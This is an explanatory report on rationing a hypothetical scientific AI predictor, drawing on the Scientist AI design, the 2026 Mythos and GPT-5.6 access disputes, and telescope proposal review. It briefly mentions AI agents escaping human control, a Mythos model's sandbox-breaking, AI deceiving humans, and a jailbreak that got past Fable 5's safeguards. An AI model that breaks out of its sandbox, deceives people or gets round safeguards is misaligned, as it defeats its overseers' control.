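# Allocating Access to a Scarce Scientific AI among Researchers and Nations

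## What is a scientific predictor, and why would access to it be scarce?

A scientific predictor is an AI system that answers questions about the world with explanations and probabilities and does not pursue goals of its own. A chemist might ask how likely a compound is to block a particular enzyme, and get back a probability and the reasoning behind it. If such a system answered better than any human expert, more people would want to use it than it could serve, and someone would have to choose among them. Astronomers have long had this problem with large telescopes. Their solutions, and those of research funders and international treaties, are the closest precedents for sharing such a system.

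No predictor of that power exists. The best-known design for one is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. Bengio and his colleagues fear that such agents might escape human control. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build Scientist AI.

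### The Scientist AI design

The 2025 proposal has two main components. A world model generates theories that would explain a body of observations, each theory being a set of statements about causes and effects. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short. An inference machine then answers questions on the strength of the weighted theories. A query consists of a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and the machine returns the probability of Y given X. In simplified form, with D for the data and T for a theory:

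P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The exact answer is a sum over all the theories, with each theory's prediction multiplied by its weight. Suppose two theories compete to explain a crop disease, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a treatment has a 90% chance of working if the first is true and a 20% chance if the second is true. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. The exact sum is infeasible to compute for any rich set of theories, so a neural network approximates it.

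In the same proposal, Bengio and colleagues want a "fresh instance" of the system to answer each query, so that nothing carries over from earlier queries and the same query sent twice gets the same result. They want this for safety, because an agent needs some lasting state in which to hold a goal, and a system that starts afresh each time has none.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design, which keeps these aims but rearranges the parts. A preparatory step rewrites most sources in the training data as records that somebody claimed something, and only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts. A Predictor learns from this data to estimate how probable a statement is in a given context, and it still keeps no memory between queries. An Explainer proposes intermediate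 statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor scores each one. The Scaffold, ordinary code that outsiders can audit, surrounds both and decides what to release.

Before the system releases an answer, a Guardrail calculates how much the answer would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is one in a million without the answer and two in a million with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so a Guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

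All this is still a specification and a set of theorems. The 2026 paper contains no finished algorithm for the preparatory step and leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt that is enthusiastic about the project, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and will first use them to monitor other AI systems. LawZero also expects the system to speed up research in fields such as medicine and climate change. But a predictor that outdoes every human expert is still hypothetical, and so is the situation that any rule for sharing one would govern.

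Questions differ in how much computing they need, which matters for sharing access. The Predictor can return a quick direct estimate, or it can average over several explanations that the Explainer samples. With ordinary averaging, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples, and a hard question can use almost any amount of computing.

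### An example facility

The calculations later in this report use an invented facility with a capacity of 10,000 query units a year. A query unit is the amount of computing and safety review that one ordinary question uses, and hard questions use many units. In its first year, the facility receives 1,200 proposals, each for 50 units.

In this hypothetical example, the requests add up to 60,000 units, so oversubscription, the ratio of units requested to units available, is 6:1. If every successful applicant gets the full 50 units, 200 proposals succeed and 1,000 fail.

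### Four shortages

The facility's 10,000 units could be too few for several reasons, and spending money to fix one may not help with the others.

Computing power is the obvious source of scarcity. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect accuracy to rise with more computing, which brings the system closer to the single best solution of its objective during training and lets it work through more explanations when it answers. Nobody has yet measured this on a working Scientist AI, but LawZero seems to take the need seriously. When NVIDIA donated computing resources, LawZero (2026) called such access essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that part of the C$300 million will go to dedicated computing infrastructure. The remedy for this shortage is to buy or rent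 more processors, or to reduce the computing each answer needs. The 2025 proposal suggests that developers could do the latter by distilling the general system into narrow ones that cover only the relevant science, since most investigations stay within one field.

A shortage of human reviewers can also limit access. The Guardrail in the 2025 proposal can refer ambiguous or high-risk questions to them. Suppose the example facility refers one question in twenty, and each referral takes a qualified reviewer a day. At one unit per question, 10,000 questions require 500 days of review, enough work for two or three full-time specialists. Doubling the computing raises that to 1,000 days. If the facility hires no more reviewers, the new capacity serves only the questions that need no review, and the others wait longer. The facility could shorten the wait by adding reviewers, who need expertise in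 fields like virology that takes years to acquire, or by using a Guardrail that refers fewer harmless questions.

Access may also be scarce because an operator deliberately restricts it, even when computing capacity is available. The operator of a Scientist AI has reason to do so, because the design's safety argument concerns goals that might arise inside the Predictor. Both papers leave deliberate misuse to other safeguards, and the 2025 proposal mentions bioweapon design and election propaganda as possible uses. More computing cannot lift such a restriction, but vetting users or better evidence about what the answers enable might.

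Many answers that are each acceptable could together add up to a serious risk, so Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, consider giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the answers. They leave the method for doing this to future work. If an operator adopted such a budget, permitted risk would run out during the year, as computing does. A proposal could then lose its place because earlier users had used up the risk budget, even if computing units remained.

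Finally, somebody has to test the answers. In the research cycle that the 2025 proposal describes, the system suggests experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and humans perform or simulate them. How much this slows research depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If each of the 200 successful teams at the example facility got 50 answers and could test five of them in a year, 9,000 of the 10,000 answers would go untested. A larger computer would increase that number. More laboratory money and staff would reduce it, as would teams asking only questions they can test.

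The laboratory shortage is also easy to mistake for a computing shortage. The system may give a probability close to 50% because it has not computed for long enough, or because the existing data do not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty and propose confidence intervals to show how much of the error comes from limited computing. Without those intervals, an allocating body could keep granting units to a question that only an experiment can answer.

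### A query and a telescope hour

Telescope time is the closest familiar comparison. It fits well in one respect, because once one team uses an hour of telescope time or a unit of computing, no other team can use it. Committees that ration telescope hours could in principle ration computing by the same methods.

The predictor's products differ from a telescope's more than its inputs do. Anyone can copy both answers and telescope data for free, but raw observations usually need calibration and expert analysis before they mean much to an outsider, whereas an answer in ordinary language with a probability attached is ready to use. Identical queries also get identical results until the developers retrain the system, so each question needs computing only once. If 30 of the 1,200 proposals contained the same ten questions, the facility could answer those ten and send copies to all 30 teams. How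 much a refused applicant loses therefore depends heavily on whether successful applicants must share their answers. At a telescope, a sharing rule seldom makes much difference to a refused applicant whose target the telescope never observed.

A query also reveals what the user is working on. Astronomers who apply for telescope time disclose a target and a reason to a small panel. A user of a predictor has to write out the hypothesis itself, with enough context to get a good answer, and in a competitive field that may be the most valuable thing the user has. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't protect the user, because the surrounding software can still store queries. In the 2026 design, the Guardrail may take a history of earlier queries into account, and human reviewers read whatever reaches them.

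A predictor's results can also be more dangerous than a telescope's. An image of a distant galaxy hardly ever helps anyone do harm, so a telescope committee can rank proposals on scientific merit and practicality alone. A predictor's operator also has to ask what a correct answer would make possible, because a scientifically excellent proposal may be the one it most needs to refuse.

Lastly, the operator of a predictor can add capacity by renting processors, if its security rules allow the system to run on them. Observing time is harder to add in astronomy, because a new large telescope takes many years to build and needs a suitable mountain, and the length of the night limits the use of existing ones. A fixed quota is therefore harder to defend for a predictor than for a telescope, since a refused applicant can reasonably ask why the facility did not buy more capacity.

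### How long the scarcity might last

Some would say the shortage is temporary. The price of a given level of AI performance has tended to fall steeply, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have tended to match the abilities of closed models after a delay. If predictors follow the same course, the shortage might end before an allocation system could be set up.

Whether the queue clears depends on demand as well as price. If the capacity that a fixed budget buys grows by a factor c each year and demand grows by a factor d, oversubscription that starts at 6:1 will be 6 × (d/c)^t after t years. If capacity doubles annually and demand stays constant, the ratio falls to 1:1 in about 2.6 years. If demand grows by half each year, it takes about 6.2 years. If demand also doubles, the ratio stays at 6:1. These rates are hypothetical, like the facility, but there is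 reason to expect d to be large. The designers say that more computing produces better answers, so users who once asked for 50 units would have good reason to ask for 500.

The argument from open-weight models is also weaker than it looks for this design. Bengio and colleagues specify in 2026 that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, because it must learn only from the specially prepared data. A rival could not get a Scientist AI just by downloading a chatbot, though an existing model might get it part of the way. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero planned to begin with open-source models to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

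The stronger reply is that access can stay restricted after a computing shortage ends. In 2026 some developers limited models to selected users for security reasons, which would still apply if processors became cheaper. Cheaper processors may even strengthen those reasons, since a malicious user could afford more attempts. Evidence that would justify lifting a restriction could also be slow to arrive. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor by two quantities, but Bengio and colleagues concede that neither is directly computable in practice. They write that tests can show a safety claim is false but cannot on their own certify that it is true. The theorem also does not cover misuse.

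A restriction keeps an ability scarce only while nobody else offers the same ability without conditions. Once someone publishes the parameters of an equivalent predictor, no operator can recall the copies. How long a restriction works therefore depends mostly on how far behind the next capable developer is and whether that developer also restricts access.

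## Who decides today who may use restricted AI models?

Nobody has a scientific predictor to ration yet, but in 2026 AI companies and the US government had to decide who could use several general-purpose models with dangerous abilities. The longest dispute was over Claude Mythos, a series of models that can find and exploit software flaws. Its developer, the US company Anthropic, offers Mythos through structured access, meaning that people use the model through a controlled service and never get a copy. Anthropic said it turned users away for security reasons, so the dispute is mostly relevant to scarcity that an operator creates on purpose.

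### Anthropic's first partners

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. On 7 April Anthropic therefore announced that it would not release the model generally and would give it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could make repairs before other developers had equally capable models. It named twelve American organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and itself, and gave access to more than 40 others that it did not name. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of the participants' use.

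Governments have had uneven access. Within a week, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, published its assessment of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes a POLITICO survey of officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model.

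The Decoder attributes the difference to technical capacity. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to hire. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, gave POLITICO a legal explanation. She said the Act's binding duties did not apply because Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market. If she is right, a developer that keeps a model off a market also avoids the rules that would let regulators there examine it. Her reading is open to dispute, because the EU's guidelines count some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

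Some of those left out pressed for access. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Bank of England asked for access on behalf of UK banks and announced in mid-April that Anthropic had promised it within days. The White House budget office was meanwhile preparing for federal agencies to use Mythos, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat earlier in the year.

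In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, and that its rival OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that diplomacy helped, but Semafor does not establish that the meeting caused the decision.

Anthropic gave its clearest selection rule on 2 June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that losing control of these partners' code would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA,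 the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

A threshold of that size favours large suppliers. A regional hospital would be unlikely to meet it, and would have to rely on its software suppliers to do so. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that total.

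### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion but chose the partners itself. That changed soon after the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only approved partners could use it.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, the same day. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. Business customers made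 this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many had built the models into their own tools, which foreign staff might use without logging in to Anthropic's service.

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says Lutnick justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of the original Glasswing partners, was among the companies that had warned of jailbreaks.

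Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says the demonstration the company reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It says officials had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order.

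The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Mayer Brown notes that a bill then before Congress would have granted the power that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed he already had.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 approved US institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. A Canadian company could not use the model, even though a Canadian engineer at an approved American company now could. Semafor also reports that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications firm. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

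*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce dropped the remaining controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. The company could again choose its own Mythos users, but Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

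### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and the company planned to start with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public statement of 26 June, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI was only notifying the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He also wrote that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

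The restriction lasted about two weeks. After a Commerce Department centre tested the model, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July. But in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denies that any permission was "required or granted", citing a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models.

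OpenAI formally made the decision, but it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models off the market and probably didn't feel free to refuse. Rejected customers also had nobody to hold responsible, since OpenAI could say the government had asked for the limit and the government could say OpenAI had set it.

### From invitations to applications

Even a well-funded public tester apparently depends on the developer's consent each time it tests a model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute for testing, although similar US organisations did get it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times for this. The article adds that Anthropic had never left the institute out before and that UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift.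 Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro. The institute was later one of three outside bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

For ordinary users, Anthropic has moved from choosing partners to vetting applicants. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and life scientists now have their own verification programme. The life science programme matters more for a scientific predictor. Fable 5.2, the public version, passes most biology research tasks to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them, so biologists whom Anthropic has not vetted get that model's answers.

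Businesses with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Anthropic's code-scanning product without passing the cybersecurity programme's checks. This narrower service may be easier to keep safe, but only subscribers can get access this way.

Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output once their credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, a drop of 68%. The vetting stayed in place, which supports the view that restrictions can outlast a shortage of computing power.

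Anthropic most recently extended access to the US public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that vetted government cybersecurity teams can now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for US government work. It also reports that some participants in the earlier pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This is the best available figure for what selective access achieved, but the participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been repaired. The company expects checking the findings to become the bottleneck, much as laboratory tests would be for a predictor.

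### Access terms for scientific tools

Tools made for science ration use in other ways. AlphaFold Server, a free Google DeepMind service, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Each job is limited to 5,000 tokens because large structures need so much computing, according to a course from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. A token is one amino acid, one nucleotide, or one atom of certain smaller or modified molecules. Users also have a daily quota of jobs. The Scientist in Progress blog post *AlphaFold 3* puts it at 30, which would allow at most 150,000 tokens a day, though Google may have changed the quota since.

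This system gives every user the same allowance, so nobody ranks proposals. It works well for many small jobs that can wait until the next day. At the example facility, dividing 10,000 query units equally among 1,200 applicants would give each about eight, too few for a project that needs 50.

Google DeepMind also restricts who may use its tools and for what. AlphaFold Server is for non-commercial use only, and users may not put its predictions into docking or screening software, which drug developers use to find promising compounds. The blog suggests that such limits protect the business of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. It gives no evidence of this motive, but the ban on docking and screening is consistent with it. Researchers who want the model itself must fill in a form, *AlphaFold 3*, and Google DeepMind promises to reply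 within two or three working days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) limit use of AlphaGenome, which interprets DNA sequences, to non-commercial work by or for non-commercial organisations such as universities.

OpenAI's rules for biologists depend more on institutional standing. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI examines their biosafety and security controls. On a separate form, *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A capable scientist without an institution would struggle to meet either set of requirements.

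Anthropic's AI for Science programme most resembles a committee that allocates telescope time, because it is the only one of these schemes that openly ranks applicants by the quality of their science. It awards researchers at research institutions up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Anthropic judges applications on scientific merit, potential impact, feasibility and the team's credentials, and they must also pass a biosecurity assessment.

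### Appeals and Bengio's objection

Few of those refused had any formal way to contest the decision. Under the June order, Anthropic could apply for a licence, but its customers had to rely on it to do so. One customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The scientific programmes offer even less recourse. Google grants access to AlphaFold 3's parameters at its "sole discretion". Under the rules of AI for Science, Anthropic's judging decisions are "final and binding", and the company does not reply individually to unsuccessful applicants, so they cannot learn what to improve.

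Influence did sometimes help secure access. The UK's central bank spoke for UK banks, and Japan's prime minister may have spoken for Japanese banks. A university laboratory or a small software company in a country with little influence in Washington had no comparable advocate.

Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, objected to the whole arrangement in April. He told Nolan that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" and asked about the companies and countries that had not received access. He wants a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, as part of an international effort.

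Anthropic's best defence is urgency. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and governments could hardly have set up an international regulator in that time. Urgency justifies a private choice in an emergency much better than it justifies a permanent system. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the right one to do the work in the medium term.

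The June order also shows that handing the choice to a single government would not resolve Bengio's objection. Foreign users lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 overnight because of a decision by a government that did not answer to them. Only a body in which those users' countries had a say would solve that problem, and none exists. If Scientist AI works before such a body is created, Bengio's organisation will face the same choice among users that he criticised Anthropic for making alone.

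## How do telescopes and synchrotrons choose among proposals, and how well?

Most large telescopes allocate observing time through a time-allocation committee, a panel of scientists that ranks proposals. Synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules, use much the same method. These facilities publish far more about their rules and results than the AI companies that choose their own users, so outsiders can check how well the method works.

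### One proposal's route to the James Webb Space Telescope

Suppose an astronomer wants 60 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) to study the atmospheres of several distant planets. She applies to the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates JWST for NASA. STScI's *JWST Key Policies* allow people of any nationality or affiliation to apply without an institution's endorsement. OpenAI's programmes for biologists are stricter about who may apply.

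In the current round, Cycle 6, applicants wait almost a year between the call for proposals and the first observations. STScI (2026) planned the call for 20 July 2026, the deadline for 30 September, panel meetings for February 2027 and decisions for the second half of March. Observations begin in July 2027.

Her application consists of a form listing targets and exposures, and an anonymous document making the scientific case. STScI first checks that the application follows the rules. In Cycle 5 it disqualified 75 of 2,930 proposals for faults such as altered templates or clues to the team's identity (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*).

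The size of a request determines who reads it. Her 60-hour request counts as Medium and goes to a discussion panel. Panel members grade proposals separately, then meet to discuss and regrade only the top 30 to 35%, so about two-thirds fail without discussion. In the meeting, the panel also considers the balance between topics and looks for projects that would produce much the same result.

Each panel starts with hours in proportion to what its applicants requested. This adapts to changes in scientific interest, but it also lets a field enlarge its share by asking for more. If a predictor's operator copied the rule, biologists would have an incentive to inflate their requests if chemists did.

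The panel may look at a team's expertise only after finalizing the ranking, and only for proposals it recommends. STScI's *Discussion Panel Meetings*, a guide for Cycle 4 reviewers, tells them to report only clear and compelling deficiencies. Such a report can eliminate a proposal but cannot move another into its place, so reviewers have one less reason to use the check to help a friend.

The committee only makes recommendations, and STScI's director decides the final allocation, according to the institute's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*. Engineers and instrument specialists then check whether the chosen observations are feasible. In Cycle 5, the director received the recommendations on 5 March 2026, eight days before STScI announced the results.

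The Daniel K. Inouye Solar Telescope in Hawaii reverses that order. The US National Solar Observatory's *Proposal Review and Selection* describes a technical committee that passes only feasible proposals to the scientific reviewers. This saves reviewers from reading impossible proposals, but technical staff must check many that will fail anyway, which JWST's order avoids. A predictor's operator could probably automate an early estimate of how many query units a project needs, which would favour checking feasibility first.

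Applicants also get reasons for the decision. For the smallest JWST requests, STScI sends applicants every reviewer's comments word for word. Disqualified applicants learn which rule they broke but receive no scientific feedback. Unsuccessful applicants to Anthropic's AI for Science programme get less explanation than that.

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several telescopes in Chile, uses a similar process. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes how three referees grade each proposal from 1 to 5. Before the panels meet, ESO removes the lowest-graded proposals, which account for 30% of the requested time. *End-to-end science operations in the era of extremely large telescopes* (2022) explains that schedulers then work down the ranked list until the time runs out, subject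 to constraints such as moonlight and weather.

### Access outside the main round

Some observations cannot wait for an annual deadline. An exploding star, for example, may fade within weeks. Observatories therefore hold back some director's discretionary time, which the director can grant between rounds. Astronomers can request this time on JWST whenever they need it, according to STScI's *JWST Getting Started on Your Proposal*.

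The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio antennas in Chile, also accepts such requests all year. But according to *Proposing observations with ALMA*, from Japan's national observatory (NAOJ), ALMA will typically not consider a proposal it has already refused in the same round. Without that rule, well-connected applicants could use the director's reserve to appeal refusals.

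Synchrotrons commonly add two more routes. Rapid access lets a team make a short measurement without waiting for the next full review, for instance to test whether a new crystal is good enough to study. A long-term proposal reserves time over several rounds for a project that cannot be completed in one visit. JWST introduced a similar long-term monitoring initiative in Cycle 5 and received 49 proposals for it.

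### Demand for telescope time

Requests to use JWST have grown quickly. The table combines figures from STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024), the Cycle 5 report by Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, and STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, a news page that includes the Cycle 6 totals.

| JWST round | Proposals | Hours requested | Oversubscription |
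|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 4 (2024) | 2,377 | about 78,000 | about 9:1 |
| Cycle 5 (2025) | 2,930 | 99,782 | about 12:1 |
| Cycle 6 (2026) | 3,639 | 138,460 | 18:1 |

The number of proposals rose by 53% in two years, but STScI is offering 7,700 hours in Cycle 6, 300 fewer than in Cycle 5. In Cycle 5, it accepted 254 of the 2,855 valid proposals, or 8.9%.

ALMA received a record 1,843 proposals for Cycle 13, requesting a record total of more than 37,000 hours on its main array, according to ESO's *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026). ESO's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) puts European oversubscription at 10.2, also a record.

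ESO's own telescopes are less crowded on average. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) reported that ESO received about 1,800 proposals a year and accepted roughly a quarter of them, but only one in eight for its most popular telescope. Mike Dunne, who directs an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, told the magazine that oversubscription is high at X-ray facilities too and that "no system is perfect".

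Astronomers are submitting more proposals and also asking for more time in each. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that the median time requested nearly tripled between Cycle 4 and Cycle 12. ALMA's available time grew from about 3,000 to 4,300 hours, yet the average number of accepted proposals fell from about 420 a year in Cycles 4–7 to 250 in Cycles 8–12. This was partly ALMA's choice, because it had encouraged more ambitious projects. The number of projects given access to a predictor could easily fall in the same way, even as its capacity grows.

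### How far reviewers agree

With so many good proposals competing, small differences in judgement decide who wins, and reviewers disagree a great deal. Carpenter and Corvillón analysed more than 20,000 ALMA proposals and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. They checked how often two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals ranked them in the same order. Panel members who had not yet spoken to each other agreed only 56 to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement to between 63 and 71%.

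Since 2021, most ALMA proposals have gone to ten reviewers who never meet, each of whom ranks ten proposals from best to worst. About 26% of proposals were ranked first by at least one reviewer and last by another. To see whether members of the old panels had agreed more, Carpenter and Corvillón converted panel scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals. The typical spread of a proposal's ranks was 2.63 places in the new system, 2.59 for panel members before discussion and 2.40 afterwards. Even after discussion, a proposal that one panel member put in the top tenth had an 18% chance of falling in another member's bottom half.

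Discussion may also lead one panel to an agreement that another panel would not share. Carpenter and Corvillón cite several studies that gave the same proposals to separate panels, including one of US National Institutes of Health reviewers by Pier and colleagues (2018). The panels' final decisions could differ substantially even when the members of each had converged. The ALMA data cannot show such differences because only one panel reviewed each proposal. Carpenter and Corvillón also cite Patat's 2018 study of ESO, which documented similar variability among astronomers.

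Reviewers seem to agree most about weak proposals. In 2014 the Gemini Observatory asked leaders of Canadian proposals to rank each other's work, then compared the rankings with its regular committee's grades. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the two, and agreement about the lowest-ranked proposals. The trial was small, and the leaders of the committee's highest-rated proposals did not take part. One astronomer said they stayed out because their proposal was sure to get top-priority time anyway.

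For the example facility, the ALMA figures allow a rough calculation. If scores follow a normal distribution and reviewers err independently, 56.5% agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about r = 0.2 between two reviewers. Averaging over k reviewers makes the result more repeatable. The correlation between the averages of two separate groups is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This gives about 0.43 for groups of three and 0.72 for groups of ten. With 200 places for 1,200 proposals and ten reviewers per proposal, about 110 of the 200 winners would win again if different reviewers judged all the proposals. With three reviewers per proposal, only about 73 would. The other winners owe their places partly to which reviewers they happened to get. This is the main argument for drawing lots among middling proposals.

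Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari pointed out in *Telescope time without tears* (2009) that peer review of this kind has no objective right answer. One astronomer may value a safe measurement and another a long shot. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show whether they pick the proposals that lead to the best science, which Carpenter and Corvillón did not try to measure.

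### Hiding the applicants' names

In dual-anonymous review, neither reviewers nor applicants know who the others are. STScI introduced it for Hubble in 2018 and for JWST in 2021, mainly to reduce gender bias. Besides leaving out their names, applicants may not identify earlier work as their own, mention their team's experience or say that the project is a student's thesis.

Christine Chen, who leads the science policy group for JWST, told Physics Today that gender bias at Hubble fell from about 5% to about 1%. The magazine also reports that students led 12% of successful JWST proposals in 2023, compared with 1–2% before dual-anonymous review. JWST did not launch until December 2021, so the earlier figure presumably comes from Hubble. If so, the two figures come from different telescopes as well as different review systems.

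Of the 240 people who led accepted JWST proposals in Cycle 5, 111 had never led one there before. Newcomers' success rate can't be calculated from STScI's summary, which doesn't give the number who applied. A young telescope with fast-growing demand would attract many first-time applicants under any rules. Williams's *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space* is more careful and uses regression to separate several influences. His earlier analysis of JWST's first three cycles supported the view that bias was falling.

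No observatory assigned proposals at random to named and anonymous review, so other changes over the same years could explain some of the improvement. ALMA changed its rules in steps, which helps a little in separating the causes. In Cycle 7 it shuffled the list of team members so that reviewers could not tell who led the project. In Cycle 8 it removed the names and also replaced most panels. Astronomers who had applied in every round used to rank above average, but their advantage had already shrunk in Cycle 7, before the panels were replaced. Carpenter and Corvillón therefore attribute the decline more to anonymity than to the new reviewers.

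First-time applicants to ALMA still receive the worst rankings on average under anonymous review, perhaps because writing a good proposal takes practice. Men's and women's rankings did not differ measurably either before or after proposals became anonymous.

A predictor's operator could not hide identities from everyone, because somebody has to screen users for misuse. But it could show security staff the names and scientific reviewers only the science, then check each team's competence after the ranking, as JWST does.

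### Applicants as reviewers

Panels become hard to staff as proposals multiply. By 2019 ALMA needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, who each had to read about 100 proposals. Partly because some astronomers repeatedly avoided serving on panels, Merrifield and Saari had suggested in 2009 that every applicant be required to assess a few competing proposals, an approach known as distributed peer review. ALMA now asks each proposing team to supply one person to review ten proposals, and rejects the team's own proposal if the reviews do not arrive.

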